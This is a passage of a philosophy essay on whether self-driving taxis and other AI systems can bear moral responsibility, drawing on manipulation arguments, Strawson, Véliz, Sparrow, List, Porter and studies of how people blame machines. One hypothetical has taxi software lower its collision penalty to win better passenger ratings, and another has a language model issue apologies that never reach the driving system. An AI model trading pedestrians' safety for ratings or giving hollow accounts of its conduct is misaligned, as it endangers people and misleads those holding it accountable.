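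A taxi resembles Ernie more than Beth, because it had no earlier values for anyone to replace. If a company programmed a taxi to run down a particular person next spring, we would blame the company. Some philosophers think a designed agent can be responsible if it meets all the other conditions, such as caring which of its motives it acts on. Even they need not blame the taxi too, because it doesn't meet those conditions.

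### Taking away the plan

Danks and Kirby's taxi differs from Ernie in that nobody planned for it to injure anyone. Fischer considers a closer version of the zygote story, in which Diana creates the same zygote by accident and has no idea what Ernie will do. He cannot see why Diana's intentions thirty years earlier should affect whether Ernie is responsible, and he concludes that Ernie is responsible in both versions. A reader who thinks the planned Ernie is not responsible could equally conclude that the accidental one isn't either. On both views, whether Diana anticipated Ernie's action makes no difference to whether he is responsible for it.

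Gudmunsen agrees that a designer's intentions don't matter, but thinks it matters whether another agent was involved at all. Gudmunsen proposes that an agent does not act autonomously if someone else's action was the "causal source" of what the agent did. The term comes from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who use it for the earlier factor that has the strongest and most reliable connection with an action across different circumstances. Brainwashers who give someone new values become the causal source of much of what that person does afterwards, but parents who decide to have a child don't become the causal source of what the child later does, because their decision is compatible with almost any life.

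The causal source of the taxi's action at the mural is hard to identify. It can't have been the developers' intention, because they wanted the taxi to stop for people. Their actions are a better candidate, since a higher collision penalty would have made the taxi brake. Gudmunsen thinks that acts of design are the causal source of most of what present artificial systems do, including systems that learn. But if the low risk estimate depended on a few photographs among millions, and slightly different photographs would have changed it, the connection between the developers' choices and this action was not very reliable. Perhaps no person was the causal source.

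That would remove one obstacle to the taxi being responsible, but the taxi would still not have shaped the values it acted on. Mele imagines a natural electrical field that changes someone's values just as brainwashing would. Gudmunsen accepts that a person who walked through it could still be autonomous, because no other agent caused her new values. Mele disagrees, and his view seems more plausible, because she had no more control over the field than Beth had over the brainwashers.

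The same can happen to a taxi. Suppose a hardware fault changes the stored penalty for a collision from 1,000 to 10. At the ordinary crosswalk, where the estimated risk is 0.05, the expected penalty is now 0.5 for driving on and 0.95 for braking, so the taxi drives on. Nobody intended or foresaw this, and nobody's action caused it. The taxi now gives much less weight to hitting people, but not because of anything it did. In much the same way, if training produces a value that no developer intended, that value comes from an accident rather than from the developers' plan.

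Some philosophers have suggested that designers could avoid manipulating a robot by choosing its desires at random. Gudmunsen replies that the designers would still have written the list the desires came from. Even without a list, a robot that got its values at random would have had no more part in choosing them than one that got them from an engineer.

### Values that a machine cannot shed

*Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) argues that robots might not be responsible even if they had consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values, because engineers would have given them their characters. Critics of machine responsibility usually name something that robots lack, such as emotions, and roboticists reply that the next generation will have it. The paper avoids this exchange by assuming that robots have every capacity critics have asked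 for.

Their argument relies on Mele's account of authentic values. A value is practically unsheddable if the agent's psychology leaves her no way to get rid of it or greatly weaken it. If she cannot shed a value and did not arrange this herself, the value is not authentically hers. This can be true even when no manipulator has replaced her earlier values, as in Mele's example of a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values already in place.

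Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the same position, even those that learn and surprise their designers. A robot that learns must have an aim, such as maximising a reward, because otherwise it would have no motivation to do anything, even learn. Engineers supply this aim, which directs what the robot learns, and the robot cannot get rid of it. The taxi at the mural, for example, could not reconsider the penalties its developers had set.

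Mele does not require an unsheddable value to come from an agent, so Hakli and Mäkelä's argument also covers the hardware fault. A taxi whose collision penalty is accidentally changed from 1,000 to 10 is as unable to shed the new value as it was the old one.

But people have unsheddable values too. Most parents could not stop caring about their children if they tried, and many never chose to start, yet this concern seems as much their own as anything could be. If so, a value can be authentic even if it is unchosen and unsheddable. In a later article, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä say that they do not object to determinism as such, and that an agent can be autonomous if its choices come from its own authentic goals and values. Gudmunsen thinks this misses the point. Frankfurt and Fischer also accept determinism, but they doubt that being designed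 makes a person's values any less her own than being born does.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, distinguishes limiting what an agent can choose from interfering with how it chooses. If someone secretly arranges a man's circumstances so that all his options harm a certain victim, he can still be responsible for stealing her identity or ruining her reputation, provided that is what he wanted to do. If the manipulator instead alters his mind so that he cannot conceive of doing anything except harming her, he is not responsible. Courtenage thinks that the design of a machine does both, because it determines what the machine seeks as well as what it can do. He allows that a sufficiently loose design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible, but he does not say how loose it must be. A robot built only to "be useful in the city" might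 come close, but a taxi with a fixed penalty for every collision does not.

### Tracing the rules back to people

In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, Patrick Hew (2014) proposes a more mechanical test, based on where a system's rules come from. Hew begins with a mousetrap. It follows a rule, to snap shut when the pressure on its trigger passes a certain level, but it deserves no blame because people supplied that rule. To apply the test, we ask what supplied a system's rules, then what supplied that supplier's rules, and so on. If every chain ends, after a finite number of steps, with people outside the system, the system is not a moral agent. Hew offers this only as a necessary condition, so a system that passes the test is not necessarily a moral agent.

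A taxi that continues to learn during its trips might learn to keep driving when it encounters a mural. That rule would come from its learning program, which came from the developers. The rule therefore traces back to outsiders, so the taxi fails the test. Hew says the same of machine learning in general, because a system may rewrite its rules for acting, but the program that does the rewriting stays as its programmer left it. Neural networks also fail if people train them.

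One could object that the developers were not the only source of the taxi's rule, because the taxi learned it from traffic. Hew would presumably answer that the traffic supplied examples, which the learning program turned into a rule. This distinction is reasonable, but it understates the role of the examples. Two taxis with the same learning program could learn opposite rules in Phoenix and San Francisco, and the program alone would not explain the difference. Still, even if the rule came partly from traffic, it doesn't follow that the taxi supplied any of its own rules.

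Adding more machines between the developers and the taxi does not make the taxi responsible either. Suppose a person builds a machine that builds another machine, and so on for many generations, until the last one makes a mousetrap. Hew argues that this mousetrap is no more to blame than one made by hand, so responsibility cannot shrink along the chain of machines. The same would hold if one program wrote the program that trained the taxi.

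Hew describes in detail only one way a system could meet this requirement. Two parts of the system would have to rewrite each other until none of the original rules remained. Hew judged in 2014 that this was beyond foreseeable technology, but the requirement does not depend on that forecast.

Hew thinks an adult in her right mind passes the test because she helps supply her own rules, but he does not explain how she began to do so. Her first ways of learning came from her genes and her parents, so at some point she must have supplied nothing herself. A loop in which programs rewrite each other also seems too easy to build. Two programs that scrambled each other's code at random would soon erase everything their programmers wrote, and if the result could still drive, it would pass the test without having chosen anything.

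### Revising one's values

Nobody chooses their first values. A child starts with desires produced by evolution and soon acquires others from her family. If she later rejects some of these, she does so because of things she already cares about. If responsibility required values with no source outside the agent, no human would be responsible.

Gudmunsen thinks that people are nonetheless different from designed machines because much of what they want comes from evolution, which is not an agent. He therefore suggests that engineers might create responsible machines by letting them evolve. The evolutionary computing of 2014 would fail Hew's test because a programmer still specified how candidates reproduced and which survived. It also seems odd that our values should be more our own because nobody designed them, since we had no more say in natural selection than a taxi has in its design.

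The difference more likely lies in what people can do with the values they start with. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a boy whose tyrannical father, a soldier, brings him up to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary, but after a few years of killing he grows uncomfortable and begins to question the army's aims and his own. He goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist. He did not choose his first values, and he must have used some of them to criticise the others, but no value was beyond criticism just because his father had instilled it. Such revision also comes in degrees, which fits the way we hold children more responsible as they grow up.

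The capacity to revise one's values separates an ordinary adult from the taxi, whichever view of manipulation is right. Waymo's taxis gave too much priority to keeping out of a school bus's way, and they had no means of concluding that this was wrong. People at Waymo reached that conclusion and changed the software. The capacity does not settle the disagreement among philosophers about Beth and Ernie, who can both reflect on their values. Beth's brainwashers made sure that her reflection would support the values she has, and Diana knew what Ernie would conclude.

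The mercenary changed his values because he came to see that what he was doing was wrong. A taxi that could change its own penalties would not necessarily be revising its values in that way. Suppose passengers give low ratings to slow trips, and the software responds by gradually lowering the collision penalty from 1,000 to 400. With the old penalty, the taxi would have braked at an estimated collision risk of 1 in 500, because driving on had an expected penalty of 2, against about 1 for braking. With the new one, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.8, so the taxi keeps going. Its values have changed on the road, in a direction its developers may never have imagined, but they changed because the software adjusted a number to improve passenger ratings.

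Porter thinks future adaptive systems might learn to act out of genuine regard for others, and that they would then bear some minimal responsibility. The taxi with the lower collision penalty has learned to please its passengers by taking greater risks with pedestrians.

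## Moral understanding, feeling and the point of blame

A pedestrian recovering from a crash may want not only compensation but also for whoever was responsible to understand what they did to her and be sorry for it. Holding someone accountable in this way seems to make sense only if they can understand what others are demanding of them. A taxi could act on its own beliefs and goals without being able to understand such demands.

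### Resentment and its targets

The philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, approached responsibility through what he called reactive attitudes. These are feelings, such as resentment and gratitude, that we have in response to the goodwill or ill will we think people have shown us. If a stranger steps on your foot because the train lurched, your foot hurts but you have little to resent. If he did it to reach a seat before you, you have reason to resent him. Someone watching may feel indignant on your behalf, which is an impersonal version of resentment.

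An excuse shows that a reactive attitude is out of place. A guide to Strawson's essay from the Open University explains that some excuses concern the action, as when the train lurched, and others concern the agent. We may excuse an agent temporarily, or because of who or how they are, as with a child or an addict. We take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, which leaves out some of the reactive ones, towards people we excuse because of who or how they are. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe it as seeing a person as someone others need to treat or manage. Engineers who investigate a crash routinely take this attitude towards the taxi.

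Tollon (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, observes that we may feel frustrated when AI systems don't meet our expectations. But frustration with a taxi that blocks a driveway is close to frustration with a jammed door. Resentment adds the thought that the other party should have shown us more regard, and that thought can be mistaken even when the feeling is strong.

Gary Watson described blame as a form of communication. On this view, a man who resents a shove is demanding more consideration, and the demand needs a listener who can understand it. Parents who scold a toddler for biting are partly teaching the child what such demands mean, and they don't expect full understanding.

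The philosophers Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that AI systems can show a "quality of will" and be blameworthy for it. The taxi at the mural is a poor example, since it gave a collision the same weight there as anywhere else. A better example would be a taxi trained in a way that led it to give half as much weight to hitting a cyclist as to hitting a pedestrian. Cyclists might complain that it cares less about them, and that would be a fair description of its driving. Whether it would also be disregarding them depends on whether a weight in a cost function can be a way of caring about anyone.

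### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms, which would include those driving a taxi, cannot be morally responsible for what they do. She compares them to a zombie that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. The zombie could give to charity or betray a friend, but it would feel no guilt about the betrayal. It could cause harm, as a hurricane can, but Véliz denies that it could be responsible for that harm.

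Véliz argues that to be accountable, an agent must be able to guide its actions by recognising that others have a claim not to suffer. She thinks that nobody can recognise this without knowing what suffering is like, and that only a sentient being, one that can feel pleasure and pain, knows that. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction. The person's aching arms are not its reason for offering, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like. For an AI system that feels nothing, Véliz writes, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with numbers to rank them. The invented planner's two penalties fit this description.

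The argument doesn't require an agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still want to relieve a woman in labour. People born unable to feel physical pain are a harder case, because they can be considerate drivers. Véliz could answer that they know fear and grief, and can use those to understand other people's pain. The argument would then require some experience of things going badly, but not pain in particular.

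Véliz mentions psychopaths to show that intelligence is not enough for moral agency, since they can be as clever as anyone and yet feel no remorse. But psychopaths can feel pain, so they have at least some of the experience that she thinks makes moral understanding possible. They seem to lack concern for other people. Someone who thinks that concern could exist without feeling can accept everything Véliz says about psychopaths and still reject her conclusion about zombies.

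*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defends a view of this kind, on which an AI system could have ethics of its own if moral reasoning, intention and reflection explained its behaviour better than outside rules or training alone did. We could then credit it with moral ownership of what it does without first finding out whether it experiences anything. As the paper acknowledges, opponents may reply that responsibility depends on experience, however well a system reasons. A zombie driver, who experiences nothing, might hit a pedestrian, visit her in hospital every week, sell the car and campaign for lower speed limits. Véliz would say that nothing moves the zombie to do any of this. It is hard to know how far to trust our intuitions about such a case, since nobody has knowingly met a zombie.

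We don't have to settle the matter to judge the taxi. Véliz calls present algorithms only "functional" moral zombies, because they resemble people in a few tasks and not in general. The taxi doesn't reflect on its driving or see what was wrong with it, so it lacks the capacities that the defenders of zombies rely on. It also lacks the feelings that Véliz requires.

Véliz also gives a reason to expect machines without moral understanding to go wrong in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a programmer wants a machine not to make people suffer and tells it not to make them cry. It will then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine is still following a proxy for suffering, which will fail again in a case nobody thought of. Cruise's rule about pulling over after a collision failed in much the same way.

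She also worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and deploy them will escape blame and become more reckless. This is a good reason to be careful about whom we accuse, but it isn't evidence about whether the taxi is a moral agent. If it were one, we would need another way to keep its developers careful.

Véliz's main opponents are Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who defended a "mind-less morality" in 2004. In their terms, an agent is *accountable* for a good or evil action if it is the source of that action, and *responsible* only if it also has the right intentional states. Accountability in this sense is much weaker than in Watson's, since it doesn't entitle anyone to an answer. A taxi that hit a pedestrian could be accountable in their sense but, in the terms used here, little more than causally responsible.

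Véliz objects that we cannot identify something as a moral agent without also evaluating it as responsible. But we can identify a dog as the source of a bite, and muzzle it, without judging its character. Floridi and Sanders's distinction between the two seems harmless when used this way, although "moral agent" is too strong a term for a dog. Porter rejects definitions of moral agency so broad that they would include a mosquito.

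### The statue of Theagenes

The reply to Danks and Kirby that treats the taxi as only a cause of the injury illustrates the sentience objection with a story from ancient Greece. Theagenes was a celebrated athlete from Thasos. After he died, one of his enemies flogged his statue every night until it fell on the man and killed him. The man's sons prosecuted the statue for murder under laws of Draco that allowed trials of inanimate objects. The Thasians found it guilty and threw it into the sea. According to the reply, blaming a taxi is just as irrational, because a thing that feels nothing can't enjoy rewards or fear punishment, so incentives can't influence it.

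The comparison with the statue, which merely fell, somewhat understates what the taxi does. The taxi detects people, predicts where they will go and selects a path. When developers use reinforcement learning, rewards and penalties also change what driving software does, even though it feels nothing. So the claim about incentives is true only of incentives that must be felt to work.

It would be sensible to move an unstable statue before it killed someone else, and nobody would need to convict it first. The same goes for taking a dangerous taxi off the road.

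Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, makes a more careful argument about autonomous weapons. He asks who would be responsible if such a weapon committed a war crime, and considers the weapon itself. To hold someone responsible, he argues, is to regard them as a fitting target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. So to hold the machine responsible, we must at least be able to imagine punishing it. We could dock its wages if it earned any, restrain it physically or through its programming, send shocks to the electrodes through which it senses damage, or destroy it. These measures might satisfy a desire for revenge, but Sparrow thinks they would be punishments only if they made the machine suffer in a way that could move us. A grieving relative, he argues, would not be consoled to hear that the machine had gone without oil or had been unable to play chess online in its spare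 time.

He offers a useful test. If we punished a machine and then learned that it was innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it something. Suppose a company scraps a taxi after a crash, then discovers that a different taxi hit the pedestrian. The company may have to apologize to its shareholders for wasting a car, but we would hardly think it had wronged the car or owed it an apology.

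A machine that passed Sparrow's test would be a moral person. He notes the paradox that armies would then have to worry about losing their robots as they do about losing soldiers. Taxi companies would face a similar problem. If a taxi could suffer enough to deserve punishment, its owners would find it hard to justify running it day and night and selling it for parts when it wore out.

One might object that blame doesn't always involve punishment. A driver who dies in a crash she caused is still to blame, although nobody can punish her. Sparrow can reply that punishment only has to be conceivable, and we can easily imagine punishing the driver if she had lived. We could imagine punishing the taxi only if we imagined it as a very different machine.

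### Companies feel nothing either

Companies are a more awkward case for Sparrow. We blame oil companies for spills and fine them, though a company feels shame only in the sense that people who work there do. In a note in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) acknowledges that we punish corporations even though it is implausible that they respond in the way Sparrow requires.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List uses companies to argue that machines could in principle be responsible. One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had been sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks the company itself should have been blamed, because the failure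 lay in how it worked as a whole. He adds that an entity does not become responsible just because blaming it would fill a gap. A hurricane, for example, isn't responsible for the damage it does, even when no human is to blame.

List argues that a responsible agent must be able to judge right and wrong and act on that judgement, and must have the relevant information and control over its choice. His account does not require consciousness. A well-organised company can meet these conditions through its procedures, such as an ethics committee whose decisions bind the rest of the firm. List calls such companies "conversable", a term from the philosopher Philip Pettit, meaning that we can challenge their actions with moral reasons and they can answer.

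One of the paper's reviewers objected that a company may be conversable only because its members are. When parents write to a taxi company about a school bus, a person who knows what it is to be frightened for a child reads the letter. List answers that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, not how, and that a machine might do so in some other way. This is possible, but companies are weak evidence that it can happen without feeling, because every company we know of has had people with feelings in it. If Véliz is right about moral understanding, the taxi can't get it from staff, as a company can.

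List does not claim that existing machines are conversable. He describes a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve, damaging a parked vehicle's mirror or mildly injuring its own passengers. No set of instructions could cover every such case, so he thinks the car would need some capacity for moral judgement. Engineers could write moral constraints into the software or train it on thousands of traffic situations labelled with the right response. Training may come closer to human judgement, but it makes compliance harder to check. Although either method might produce a car that swerves when it should, neither would by itself enable the car to discuss with people whether it should have swerved.

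A company might try to add the discussion separately by installing a language model that answers complaints on the taxi's behalf. When the injured pedestrian asks why the taxi didn't stop, the model writes that it is deeply sorry and should have been more careful. If nothing she says to the model can affect the planner, her complaint never reaches the system that was driving.

Connecting the model to the planner would help, but perhaps not enough. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that accountability is a position in a shared practice, not a capability that a language model could acquire by becoming more powerful. Whoever holds that position can face challenges and sanctions, and bears the consequences when others stop accepting their word. A surgeon has this kind of stake because she can lose her licence. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an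 artificial system such a position. If they could, some of what accountability requires would have to come from how people treat the taxi, so engineers could not build it in.

### A car that stops to help

Porter suggests that future systems might bear a small share of responsibility, and gives the example of Myrtle, a self-driving car taking its owner to the supermarket. Myrtle detects a woman lying on the pavement beside a pushchair and three small children. It leaves the route it has calculated to be best, stops beside her and calls an ambulance. Nobody trained it to do this, and it picked up the habit of helping by observing how people behave. It has also set back its own goal to serve someone else's. Porter thinks that Myrtle would then be acting for a moral reason, if only in a thin sense.

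A sceptic might say that Myrtle has simply learned that helpful cars do better in the long run. Porter answers that cooperation usually benefits people too, and we still call it altruism. That is a fair point, but a generous person doesn't usually help *in order to* benefit later, and we would want to know whether Myrtle does. We could test this by training it where stopping never brings a later reward. If Myrtle stopped only when doing so brought a later reward, it would be showing very little regard for the woman on the pavement.

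Porter says that acting for a moral reason is not enough for responsibility, since small children sometimes comfort people in distress. The car would also need some control over and awareness of what it does. If cars like Myrtle became common, people might feel grateful to them, or resentful if they stopped for some people but not others. Porter thinks these reactions could be fitting. Pity would not be fitting, nor would anger meant to make the car realise what it had done, because the car would still lack empathy and consciousness. Porter compares such cars to people who are eligible for some kinds of blame but not others, as someone with dementia may be.

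The taxi at the mural would not share responsibility even if it had Myrtle's abilities. In Porter's theory, a machine with those abilities shares responsibility with the people who delegated the task when it departs from that task. The taxi carried out its task, though badly. Its developers didn't expect the result, but that alone doesn't make the action a departure from the task.

### Correction without blame

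Porter adds that if Myrtle went wrong, it would make sense to re-educate it but not to make it suffer. Developers can already do something like re-education by retraining the taxi's networks on new examples and installing the update on every car. They can also withdraw cars from service. The question is whether any of this amounts to holding the taxi responsible.

After a crash that was nobody's fault, a bus company might send the driver on a course because the road layout has changed. She would have no reason to take offence, but if the company formally reprimanded her instead, she could protest that she had done nothing wrong. Correction is justified if it makes future driving safer, whether or not the driver was at fault. Blame concerns what she has already done, and it can be fitting even when there is nothing left to correct, as when a drunk driver has since given up both drinking and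 driving.

Companies take precautions with their taxis that look like correction. Waymo, for example, took a routine precaution when it kept its cars off freeways after some had entered closed lanes. The restriction resembles one of Sparrow's punishments, a loss of liberty imposed through programming. But it would be grossly unjust as a punishment, because it applied equally to thousands of cars that had never entered a closed lane.

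Reinforcement learning may seem to narrow the difference, because it trains software with something that engineers call a penalty. Here is an invented example. A program keeps a score for each action it could take when a person is standing near a mural, and the score is its estimate of the reward that will follow. The score is −0.5 for driving on and −1 for braking, so the program drives on. In the simulator this causes a collision, for which the program receives a reward of −1,000. A common learning rule then moves the old score a small part of the way towards the result, in this case one hundredth:

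new score = −0.5 + 0.01 × (−1,000 − (−0.5)) = −10.495

The program now brakes at murals. An engineer could have produced the same program by typing −10.495 in place of −0.5. Nobody would call the typing a punishment, and nothing in the finished program shows how the number was changed. With people, how the change comes about matters a great deal. If surgeons secretly altered a reckless driver's brain so that he always braked, they would make the roads safer without anyone holding him responsible. A driver who takes criticism to heart changes because she sees that it is right, and she could also have rejected it as unfair.

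Besides, the collision that led to the penalty happened in a simulator and hurt nobody. Tigard mentions a standard objection that theories justifying blame by its results may not properly separate wrongdoers from everyone else. Training software is an extreme case because most of the penalties are for simulated events.

Making a penalty painful for the taxi wouldn't turn it into blame. A dog that cringes when its owner shouts feels the correction, and may stop chewing shoes, but we don't think it owes anyone an apology. So even if responsibility requires the capacity to suffer, as Sparrow argues, that capacity isn't enough, because the taxi would also have to understand what the suffering was for.

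Some philosophers accept a looser notion of blame. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) separate whether an AI system deserves blame from whether blaming it makes sense. They answer the second question by looking at what blame does for us. They doubt that retribution is valuable, and think that blame could hardly harm a system that has no painful experiences. But blame can also change how its target behaves in future, and they argue that it has enough useful effects of this kind to give us some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons might outweigh it. Judging blame by its effects may also be consistent with Strawson, whose position McGeer (2014) interprets as consequentialist.

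Blame, understood broadly, includes both open anger and calmly unfriending someone online. A passenger who gives a taxi one star after a frightening trip might count as blaming it. The rating may well lead to safer driving, but only because someone at the company, or a program the company runs, uses it to decide what to change, so the passenger's anger works as a fault report. Shouting at the car would not make it drive more safely unless the developers had built it to learn from shouting.

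Tigard also wants to show how people might hold AI systems responsible, using general methods that apply to very different kinds of things. Tigard concedes that these methods will fall short of the robust responsibility we ascribe to one another, and that sanctions are less likely to work on a system that has surpassed human intelligence. Holding the taxi responsible in this weaker sense is unobjectionable, but it doesn't support Danks and Kirby's conclusion, which was about who deserves blame for the pedestrian's injuries.

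It may not matter much if the taxi can't be blamed in the fuller sense. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, argues that artificial agents do not threaten the benefits of praise and blame that we ought to care about. We can at least get safer driving from a taxi by correcting it.

### The car, the version or the fleet

Anyone who blames the taxi has to say what they are blaming, because the car and its software can be separated in a way that a human driver's body and mind cannot. The same software can run in thousands of cars at once, and its developers can replace it overnight.

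Blaming the car could miss the software that was driving it. The car is the natural choice because it hit the pedestrian at the crosswalk, but mechanics could move its computer into another car the next morning. Blame would then stay with the bodywork and brakes, which were not at fault, while the software that hit her would be driving passengers in another car.

Suppose that the computer stays where it is and the company installs an update, after which the car stops at murals. A person who reforms remains answerable for what she did before. She can remember it, explain what she was thinking and say that she regrets it. The updated car may have a recording of the crash. List describes a proposal for an "ethical black box", which would store a robot's sensor readings and internal states as a flight recorder does. This would be very useful to investigators, but the software now driving the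 car has no attitude towards what was recorded, and it would not have hit the pedestrian.

Blaming the software version fits the engineering better. Waymo's school-bus defect, for example, came with a release and was in every car that ran it. But a version is a set of instructions that does nothing until a car runs it. A car that spent the day in a depot has the same defect in its copy as the car that passed the bus, so if the version is to blame, what we are blaming was present in both cars.

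Software updates make it harder to say what would be blamed or punished. Once every car has new software, the old version exists only in an archive. Deleting it would be the nearest equivalent to an execution, but would also destroy evidence. If the new release had a worse fault, the company might reinstall the version that caused the crash. A release that changed only the passenger's screen would also get a new version number, but presumably should still bear any blame for the previous day's crash. We could ignore changes that don't affect driving, but somebody would still have to decide how many numbers in a network can change before it becomes a different driver.

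The last candidate for blame is the fleet. List counts a collection as an agent only when we need to treat it as one to explain what it does, which rules out, for example, the pedestrians who happen to be on a street. Cars that run the same software separately behave alike, but we can explain what each one does without mentioning the others. A fleet would be a better candidate if a central program directed all the cars and pooled what they learned. Even then, it would be odd to blame a fleet in the middle of an update. Waymo took almost two weeks to replace the school-bus software, so during that time the fleet may have included both corrected cars and cars that still had the fault.

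Companies' staff and policies also change, but we still hold companies responsible for what they did years ago. They keep records of past decisions, and somebody has the authority to admit on the company's behalf that a decision was wrong. When Waymo explained the school-bus defect to the regulator, it was answering for software it had already replaced.

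## Whom people blame, and when they see a will in a machine

Some people with no training in philosophy blame the car for a crash. Psychologists study such judgments by describing machines and accidents to volunteers and asking them to rate how much mind, free will or blame they attribute to each party. These studies can test whether ordinary people reason as Danks and Kirby do, seeing a will in a machine that does something unexpected and then holding it responsible.

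### Surprise and the appearance of a mind

Many people scold or swear at their computers when something goes wrong. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) suggests that we do this partly to make sense of the machine. We understand other people by working out what they want, so we try the same method on things that puzzle us.

The researchers first asked 49 students how often their computers went wrong and how much the computers seemed to have minds of their own. The more often a student's computer went wrong, the more it tended to seem to have a mind, with a correlation of 0.52. But people whose computers often fail may differ in other ways, such as knowing less about computers, so the researchers then varied the machines' behaviour themselves.

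In one experiment, 32 people read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that moves around. Some read a predictable version, in which the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. Others read an unpredictable version, which said only that Clocky would do one or the other. Participants rated each gadget from 1 to 7 for having a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. That is a difference of only a third of a point, near the bottom of the scale, although the reported effect size, 1.03, sounds large. The unpredictable gadgets were also harder for their owners to control, which may have affected the ratings as much as the unpredictability did.

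In another experiment, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum put ten yes-or-no questions to a computer program they believed was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. The program answered at random, saying "yes" to five questions for some visitors, eight for others and two for the rest. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for mind was 1.87 with the even split, 1.57 with mostly "yes" and 1.26 with mostly "no". Only the difference between the even split and mostly "no" was statistically significant by itself. Visitors therefore saw slightly more of a mind in Asimo when its answers were least predictable, although randomness gives a machine no control over what it does.

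The ratings also depended on whether observers had a reason to predict the robot's behavior. Waytz and colleagues showed 63 people videos of a robot doing chores and offered some of them a dollar for each correct prediction of what it would do next. Those people gave the robot an average of 2.20 out of 7 for mind, compared with 1.65 among the others, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. Both groups watched the same videos, so the difference came from the viewers. Turing made a similar point in his reply to Lovelace when he traced his surprise at machines to his own hurried calculations.

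People who say that a gadget has a mind of its own may mean it at least partly literally. Waytz and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 volunteers while they rated gadgets. The unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a region at the front of the brain that is also active when we think about other people's minds. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same region has other functions, such as processing rewards.

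Surprise alone, then, makes a machine seem a little more like it has a mind. But the average ratings stayed below the midpoint of the scale in all four experiments. The researchers also averaged ratings of free will with those of consciousness, emotions and other traits, and they did not ask whether a machine had chosen what it did or deserved blame for it. A person might well say that an unpredictable alarm clock has a mind of its own without thinking it deserves blame.

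### Robots that learn and robots that feel

Danks and Kirby also hold the taxi responsible when it has learned something its developer did not intend. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall (2020) tested whether learning makes a machine seem freer. They asked 324 students to imagine either humans or robots that only an X-ray could distinguish from humans. Some read that the robots learned from experience, and others that engineers had programmed them in advance with everything they needed. The humans and robots did the same things, such as gently freeing a dog's paw from a grate.

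The students rated the robots much lower than they rated the humans, by about one and a half standard deviations for free will and one and a quarter for moral responsibility. Whether the robots learned made no discernible difference to any rating, in this study or the next. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people may picture every robot as fully programmed in advance, even after reading a few sentences about learning. The robots in the story behaved sensibly, so the study doesn't show how people would judge one that had learned the wrong lesson.

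In the second study, 278 students read either that the robots really felt pain and emotions or that they only appeared to. Students rated the robots with feelings about 0.3 points higher for free will on a seven-point scale, a barely statistically significant difference, but not significantly higher for moral responsibility. The difference in free will disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much students thought the robots could feel emotions, including guilt, shame and regret. Being able to hear music or smell food seemed to add nothing further. The students may have been connecting free will with caring about how things turn out. But they rated emotions and free will in the same questionnaire, so the study cannot establish that one judgement led to the other.

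An earlier study, published by Joshua Shepherd in 2015, did find an effect on judgments of responsibility. Participants read about Sal, a robot that finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. They tended to judge Sal free and responsible if they were told that the robots were conscious, and neither if they were told that the robots were not. The results may differ because Shepherd asked about a particular theft, while Nahmias and colleagues asked about robots in general.

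### Who gets the blame for a crash

People do not always blame a machine more when it seems to have more of a mind. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, and others had a car that could control its own steering and speed. For some of the second group, the car was called "Iris" and had a woman's voice, which gave them information that the other participants got from the experimenter. During the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash that the researchers had designed to be virtually unavoidable.

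Participants who had a self-driving car blamed it and its makers for the crash more than those with an ordinary car blamed theirs. The effect size was 1.29 for a nameless self-driving car and 0.85 for one called Iris. People rated Iris as smarter and better at anticipating events than the nameless car, yet they blamed it less (effect size 0.44). The researchers explain this by saying that people trusted Iris more, and that when someone hits a driver we consider competent, we blame the person who hit them. That explanation would not apply if Iris had driven into a pedestrian, and the experiment did not include a crash that was the car's own fault.

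*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies in which the blame people gave to automated vehicles and to human drivers depended on how difficult the situation was. If harder situations drew less blame, as one would expect, people were treating difficulty as an excuse, even for a machine, whereas on Danks and Kirby's argument the odd paint counts against the taxi. People still blamed the automated vehicles more than the human drivers, whether or not the situation was harder for machines.

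*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), a preprint of a paper published in 2020, described cars that had killed a pedestrian while a primary and a secondary driver shared control. When one driver was a human and the other a machine, and both made errors, people reduced the machine's share of the blame. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore be too lenient about software faults, and suggest that national safety laws may work better than lawsuits.

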